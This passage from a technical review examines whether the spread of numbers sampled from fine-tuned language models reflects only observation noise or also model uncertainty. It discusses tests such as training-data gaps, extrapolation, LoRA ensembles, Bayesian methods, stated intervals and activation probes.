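The remedy is to let the correction depend on the input. The simplest way is to divide the inputs into groups and calculate a correction factor for each, but this requires much more data. With ten groups of 200 held-out observations each, the typical error in each factor would be about 5%. With 20 observations per group, it would be 16%, and the correction might make the spread less accurate overall.

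Jordahn and colleagues offer a smoother alternative. They keep the trained network fixed and use held-out data to fit a new variance estimate, a simple function of the network's internal activations at several layers. Using only the last layer could fail because training the network to predict the mean may discard information about the noise. In their example, one input variable determines the mean and another determines the noise, so a network trained only on the mean can predict it without retaining the second variable.

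One test of the method used QM9, a data set of calculated properties of small molecules. For one property, the internal energy at absolute zero, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −3.46, compared with −2.93 when a network learned the mean and variance together and −2.85 with the same variance for every molecule. The method does not change the mean predictions.

These were not language models, but the approach needs only a fixed prediction and access to internal activations, and open-weight language models provide both. The draws would supply the centre of the predicted distribution, and their spread could help estimate the new variance. Where the draws have collapsed to a single value, the new variance estimate could restore a spread that varies with the input, which no scaling factor can do.

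These corrections all depend on held-out data that resemble the cases where people will use the model. A factor calculated for x between −10 and 0 may be wrong at x = 5, and even the conformal guarantee no longer applies there.

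## Does the spread show how confident the model is?

The spread of a fine-tuned model's predictions may match the noise in its data, which is how much new measurements scatter around the true average. The spread may also show how far to trust the predictions, but then it must also account for the likely error in the model's estimate of that average. This error matters most where the model has had little data. With dense training data, the spread would be nearly the same under both claims, so a match between spread and observation noise supports the first but hardly tests the second.

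### Noise plus doubt about the mean

Many different sets of model weights can fit the same training data about equally well. Let θ stand for one such set, with mean prediction μ_θ(x) and noise variance σ_θ²(x). The total variance of a new measurement is then

Var(y | x) = average of σ_θ²(x) + variance of μ_θ(x),

where the average and the variance run over all plausible θ. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025), a paper on regression networks, uses this formula to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The first term is the observation noise and the second is the model uncertainty. If two sets of weights are equally plausible and predict means of 9 and 11, each with a noise variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 1 = 2.

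Draws from one fine-tuned model all use the same weights, θ. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* interprets such a model as an estimate of the density of y given x, with θ fixed. A noise check tests that estimate, but it does not involve the other weights that would have fitted the data equally well.

The next table shows how much model uncertainty widens the full predictive distribution when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the number of measurements whose average would be equally uncertain.

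| Standard deviation of the doubt about f(x) | Full predictive spread | Equivalent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

With a doubt of 0.2, a noise check can hardly show whether the spread includes model uncertainty. A hundred draws at each of 101 inputs could detect a spread 2% larger than the noise, but an unusual training sample can shift the learned noise level by about as much. To separate the two explanations, the tester would need roughly ten training sets, with a fine-tuning run for each. With a doubt of 1, the spread should be 41% larger than the noise, and even LIFT's 20 draws per input would show that across a grid.

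The spread predicted by a single set of weights can still include some model uncertainty, because when the predicted centres are imperfect, the loss on new data is lowest with a spread slightly larger than the noise. But this only works where the training data contain cases that let the model learn how large its errors are.

### A program that copies its neighbours

A program could store the training examples and learn nothing from them. For a query at x, it finds the 20 nearest training inputs, picks one at random, and outputs its y-value.

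On the test function f(x) = 50 + 8 sin(x/2), with 1,000 training examples and constant noise of 1, the program's spread would be about 0.97 where the curve is flat and 1.07 where it is steepest. At any one input, the spread would typically be off by another 16% because it depends on only 20 stored values. The spread of twenty draws from a perfect model varies just as much, so the program would look only a little rougher on a plot like LIFT's. On LIFT's steeper cosine, the slope of the curve would inflate the program's spread. A few more lines of code would correct this by fitting a straight line to the 20 neighbours and adding one of their 20 deviations from the line, chosen at random, to the line's value at the input.

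Such a program can also make good point predictions. With one input variable, Dinh and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline had a lower error than both GPT models on all six functions. On the cosine function, its relative absolute error was 0.14, compared with 0.38 for GPT-J and 0.44 for GPT-3.

Now suppose that the training set has no inputs between −3 and 3, and the query is x = 1. All 20 neighbours lie just above 3, where the curve is at about 58. The true value is 53.8, so the program is off by about 4, but its spread is still about 1. At x = 14 it predicts about 42 when the true value is about 55, again with a spread of 1. The program passes the noise check, but its spread does not widen at either point to reflect the larger error.

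Passing the noise check is therefore not enough to infer self-knowledge, because a procedure with no representation of its own errors also passes. Language models don't necessarily copy neighbouring training examples as that procedure does. GPT-J has no table of training examples to consult when it answers, and it may have learned something much more general, but the noise check can't distinguish these possibilities.

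One could argue that, for a user's purposes, a program has self-knowledge if its uncertainty matches its errors. If all queries resemble the training data, nearly all the error is noise, and the program's spread does show how far to trust its answers. On this view, requiring introspection as well would confuse it with reliability.

There is also evidence that a single model's token probabilities can reflect doubt where there is no observation noise. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The answer is given as an exponent of ten, in this case 13. From GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for the first token, they built the smallest set of integers with a total probability of at least 90%. These sets contained the right answer 85% of the time. Because each question has one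 fixed answer, a distribution that reflected only random variation in the right answer would have had almost no spread.

I think this is the best case for reading confidence from the spread, and it holds for familiar inputs.

The spread is less convincing as a sign of confidence when inputs are unfamiliar. A general chat model has trained on many kinds of questions that it could get wrong, whereas a fine-tuning set with inputs between −10 and 10 contains no example of an error at x = 14. Fine-tuning on that set therefore doesn't adjust the spread at x = 14. The model's behaviour there depends on its earlier training, and only a test can show whether that is adequate.

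### Tests the copying program would fail

A better test is to vary how much information the training data contain about f(x) while keeping the noise the same. There are four practical ways to do this.

| Test | Draws that reflect only noise | Draws that also include model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap in the training inputs | Spread stays at the noise level | Spread grows towards the middle of the gap |
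| Query outside the training range | Spread stays at the noise level | Spread grows with distance |
| Train on fewer examples | Spread stays the same | Spread grows |
| Fine-tune several times | Centres differ between runs, but each run's spread equals the noise | Each run's spread exceeds the noise by enough to cover those differences |

These tests work best with constant noise. When the noise rises with x, as in LIFT, wider draws at x = 14 might only continue that trend. *FDN* uses constant noise in its experiments, so any change in its predicted variance from one input to another comes from the model-uncertainty term.

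For the third test, suppose the uncertainty about f(x) has a variance of 40/n after training on n examples. The full spread should then be 1.02 with 1,000 examples, 1.08 with 250 and 1.41 with 40. A plot of the squared spread against 1/n should be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the noise variance. But small training sets are easier to memorise, so a spread well below 1 at n = 40 would be a sign of memorisation.

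Testing whether the model's spread is right in gaps takes many gaps or many functions, with a separate fine-tuning run for each function. Fresh observations at one input all share the error in the centre of the model's prediction there. Two hundred of them therefore measure precisely how wrong that one prediction is, but not whether the spread suits such predictions in general.

The right spread inside a gap also depends on how sharply the curve might bend, which the training data don't determine. A tester can avoid this problem by drawing random curves from a Gaussian process, because the correct predictive distribution can then be calculated. The language model isn't given the family the curves come from, so a moderate mismatch with that distribution would be acceptable, but not a spread that stays at 1 while the typical error is 4.

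Wider draws are not sufficient evidence either, because an unusual input may just make the model produce more stray digits. The spread should also be larger where the errors are larger, and about 90% of new observations across many gaps should fall inside the 90% intervals.

### What LIFT found in gaps and beyond the data

Dinh and colleagues ran a gap test and an extrapolation test on their six functions, but evaluated only point predictions. In the gap test, they trained the models on inputs from −10 to −3 and from 3 to 10, then tested them on inputs between −3 and 3. The GPT models did well only on the linear function and were worse overall than the standard methods, though none of those did well on every function.

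The extrapolation test used 200 training examples with inputs between −10 and 10, and queries with inputs as far out as 15. The GPT models tended to output values from the training data, so their answers stayed within the range of the training outputs. The linear function reaches 9 at x = 10 and 13.5 at x = 15, so an answer within that range is at least 4.5 too low at x = 15.

The copying program has the same limitation, since it can only output stored values. The resemblance is suggestive, but it concerns the centre of the predictions, not their spread. Dinh and colleagues did not score the spread in either test, and all the inputs in their noise test lay within the training range. If the draws at x = 15 had a standard deviation of 5, the spread would have been wide enough to indicate the model's error, whereas a standard deviation of 0.1 would have meant the model was badly overconfident.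 Twenty draws per input at temperature 1 would have been enough to distinguish these cases. Park and colleagues later plotted a model's spread beyond its training range, but did not score it against the known values.

### Disagreement between fine-tuning runs

Repeated fine-tuning gives a direct estimate of both terms in the variance formula. With R runs and K draws from each at one input, let m_r and s_r be the mean and standard deviation of the draws from run r. Then

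within-run variance = (1/R) Σ s_r²

between-run variance = (variance of the R means) − (within-run variance)/K.

The subtraction removes the variation between run means that comes from having only K draws per run. Suppose five runs with 100 draws each have means of 9.7, 10.1, 10.4, 9.9 and 10.4, and a within-run variance of 1. The variance of the means is 0.095, and subtracting 1/100 leaves a between-run variance of 0.085. The between-run standard deviation is therefore about 0.29, and the combined spread is √1.085, or 1.04.

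The within-run variance can include uncertainty about the centre as well as noise. If it does, adding the variance between runs counts that uncertainty twice. With artificial data, the tester can check this by comparing the within-run variance with the known σ².

What the spread measures also depends on what changes between runs. Changing only the random seed shows how much the predictions depend on chance events in training. Generating new training data shows how much they depend on the sample, which is closer to the usual meaning of model uncertainty. For real data, a tester can approximate this by resampling the training set with replacement. But all the runs start from the same pretrained weights, so they may make similar errors. If every run handles a gap in the training data by repeating the values at the gap's edge, the spread there will be small even though the predictions are wrong.

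Keeping several fine-tuned copies of a large model takes a lot of memory. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) proposed training several small LoRA adapters on one shared model instead. They reported consistent gains in accuracy and in the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) used the approach to separate the two kinds of uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. They trained five adapters for Mistral-7B and averaged their answer probabilities. The entropy of the average measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the part due to disagreement. If all five models give the same two options equal probability, this part is zero. If each model is certain but they choose different options,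 all the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, validation loss was lowest after about three passes through the data. With further training, the individual models became more confident in wrong answers, but not always in the same ones, so the average of the five models' predictions deteriorated less. On two sets of exam questions, the ensemble was no better than a single model, which Balabanov and Linander attribute to the small training sets.

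Disagreement did not reliably indicate unfamiliar material. Members of the ensemble trained on science and mathematics questions disagreed more on new questions from those subjects than on questions about social science or everyday reasoning. Balabanov and Linander suggest that the science questions were too hard for the model to learn the right features. In regression, a difficult region inside the training range could therefore produce more disagreement than an easy region outside it.

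### Bayesian methods for text regression

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of adding model uncertainty to text regression. Their models processed text with BERT, an earlier pretrained language model, or with a version of it that turns sentences into vectors. An added layer then produced the number, so the models didn't write it out as digits. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction 30 times with different random parts of the network switched off each time. Others put a probability distribution on the weights of the last layers or fit a Gaussian process to the sentence vectors.

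In one task, models rated how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5. They trained on 5,749 general sentence pairs and then rated biomedical and clinical pairs as well. Wang and colleagues expected wider intervals on the unfamiliar text. The table gives their measure of average predicted width and then the correlation between predictions and human ratings.

| Method | General pairs | Biomedical pairs | Clinical pairs |
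|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.215 / 0.868 | 0.137 / 0.838 | 0.188 / 0.795 |
| Gaussian process | 1.621 / 0.847 | 1.609 / 0.726 | 1.604 / 0.723 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 1.632 / 0.810 | 1.325 / 0.684 | 1.506 / 0.672 |

The correlation fell in every case, but the average width never rose. For dropout, the calibration error rose from 0.181 to 0.280 on the biomedical pairs and to 0.199 on the clinical ones. Correlation also depends on how varied the ratings are, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the errors. Even so, these methods did not widen their predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and a noise check does not test whether they do.

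### Newer methods, mostly for classification

Recent methods estimate model uncertainty with less compute. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over adapter weights in one training run. Training takes about 1.23 times as long as ordinary LoRA and uses almost no extra memory, while the ensemble in the paper needs about three times the training time and memory of ordinary LoRA. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) lists several alternatives, including one that converts a trained adapter into a Bayesian one without further gradient-based training.

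Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose the method closest to addressing the gap problem in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*. The method steers fine-tuning towards weights that give high uncertainty on inputs meaningfully different from the training data. This improved calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but the tests were on classification. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses an ensemble of fine-tuned Gemma checkpoints, but for answering questions rather than predicting measurements.

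*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes a network for numeric outputs that estimates noise and model uncertainty separately. One part predicts the noise variance. The other, called an epinet, takes a random number as an extra input and shifts the mean prediction accordingly, so varying that number at a fixed x shows how uncertain the mean is. The network is not a language model. A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that separates noise from model uncertainty in numbers sampled from a fine-tuned language model, though it may have missed one.

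### Intervals that the model states in words

Instead of sampling, a user can ask a model for a 90% interval. Epstein and colleagues compared such intervals with the sets they built from token probabilities, using the same GPT-4o-mini model:

| Target coverage | Stated intervals | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated intervals were far too narrow, and asking for a higher confidence level did not help. Quantiles from a fixed set of draws can't fail in quite this way, because the 99% interval always contains the 90% one. The token-probability intervals had better coverage than the stated ones, but at the 90% level they scored worse on a measure that penalises both width and misses (33.3 compared with 27.9; lower is better).

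Epstein and colleagues propose that a model asked for lower and upper bounds behaves as if it had access to only a random part of its own distribution. If so, a user could ask many times and form an interval from a low quantile of the lower bounds and a high quantile of the upper ones. In the extreme case, where that part is a single point, each bound is a random draw from the distribution. The proposal would explain why coverage stops rising, but the mechanism is assumed rather than observed.

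Stated uncertainty is not always worse than uncertainty read from token probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that stated confidence is often too high, but cites work on public opinion in which the distributions models reported in words were closer to the real ones than those read from token probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated percentages and verbal hedges on multiple-choice questions, and rechecks the results for token probabilities and hedges without the answer options. The same comparison on noisy measurements would be useful.

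A model fine-tuned only to complete "y=" with one number may no longer respond sensibly when asked for an interval. The original model could respond, but it has not learned from the fine-tuning data, so its interval would reflect its own uncertainty rather than the fine-tuned model's.

### Distributions read from the model's activations

Piskorz and colleagues trained probes to predict the distribution of a model's sampled outputs from its internal activations. The probes' predictions closely matched the samples, which shows that the activations predict the sampled spread. But because the probes were trained on the model's own samples, this agreement doesn't show that either the predictions or the samples match real observations.

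The agreement weakened on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues used about 45,000 sequences from 31 real data sets, and the coverage of the 90% intervals depended on what the probe had trained on:

| Probe's training data | Share of the model's draws inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Other sequences from the same real data sets | 88.5% |
| Different real data sets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic data only | 67.7% |

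So a probe can misjudge the model's spread when a user most needs to know it. Its main advantage is speed. In Piskorz and colleagues' tests on synthetic series, the probe's point predictions of the next value were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 draws, and slightly less accurate than the average of all 100.

A fine-tuned model's activations sometimes contain more accurate information than its written answer. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* reports that, for band gaps, probes on intermediate layers matched or beat the text output in three model families. For the dielectric constant, the probes' error was about three times that of the text output, mainly because they failed on materials with unusually high values. The study tested point predictions, so it does not show whether the activations also contain a better estimate of uncertainty.

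The same study warns against treating agreement between answers as confidence. Before fine-tuning, models often gave nearly the same wrong number in ten runs. Fine-tuning improved accuracy, but consistency was still not a reliable sign of it. Part of that consistency came from sampling at a temperature of 0.1. If the temperature applied to whole answers, it would shrink the spread of a normal distribution to about a third. The warning therefore applies less strongly to answers drawn at temperature 1.

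A probe could also learn from the model's errors on held-out observations instead of its draws. It would then estimate how wrong the prediction is likely to be, including errors in the centre that the draws do not reflect. But to learn how large the errors are in the gap or beyond the training range, it would need held-out cases from those regions, and anyone who has such cases could add them to the training data.
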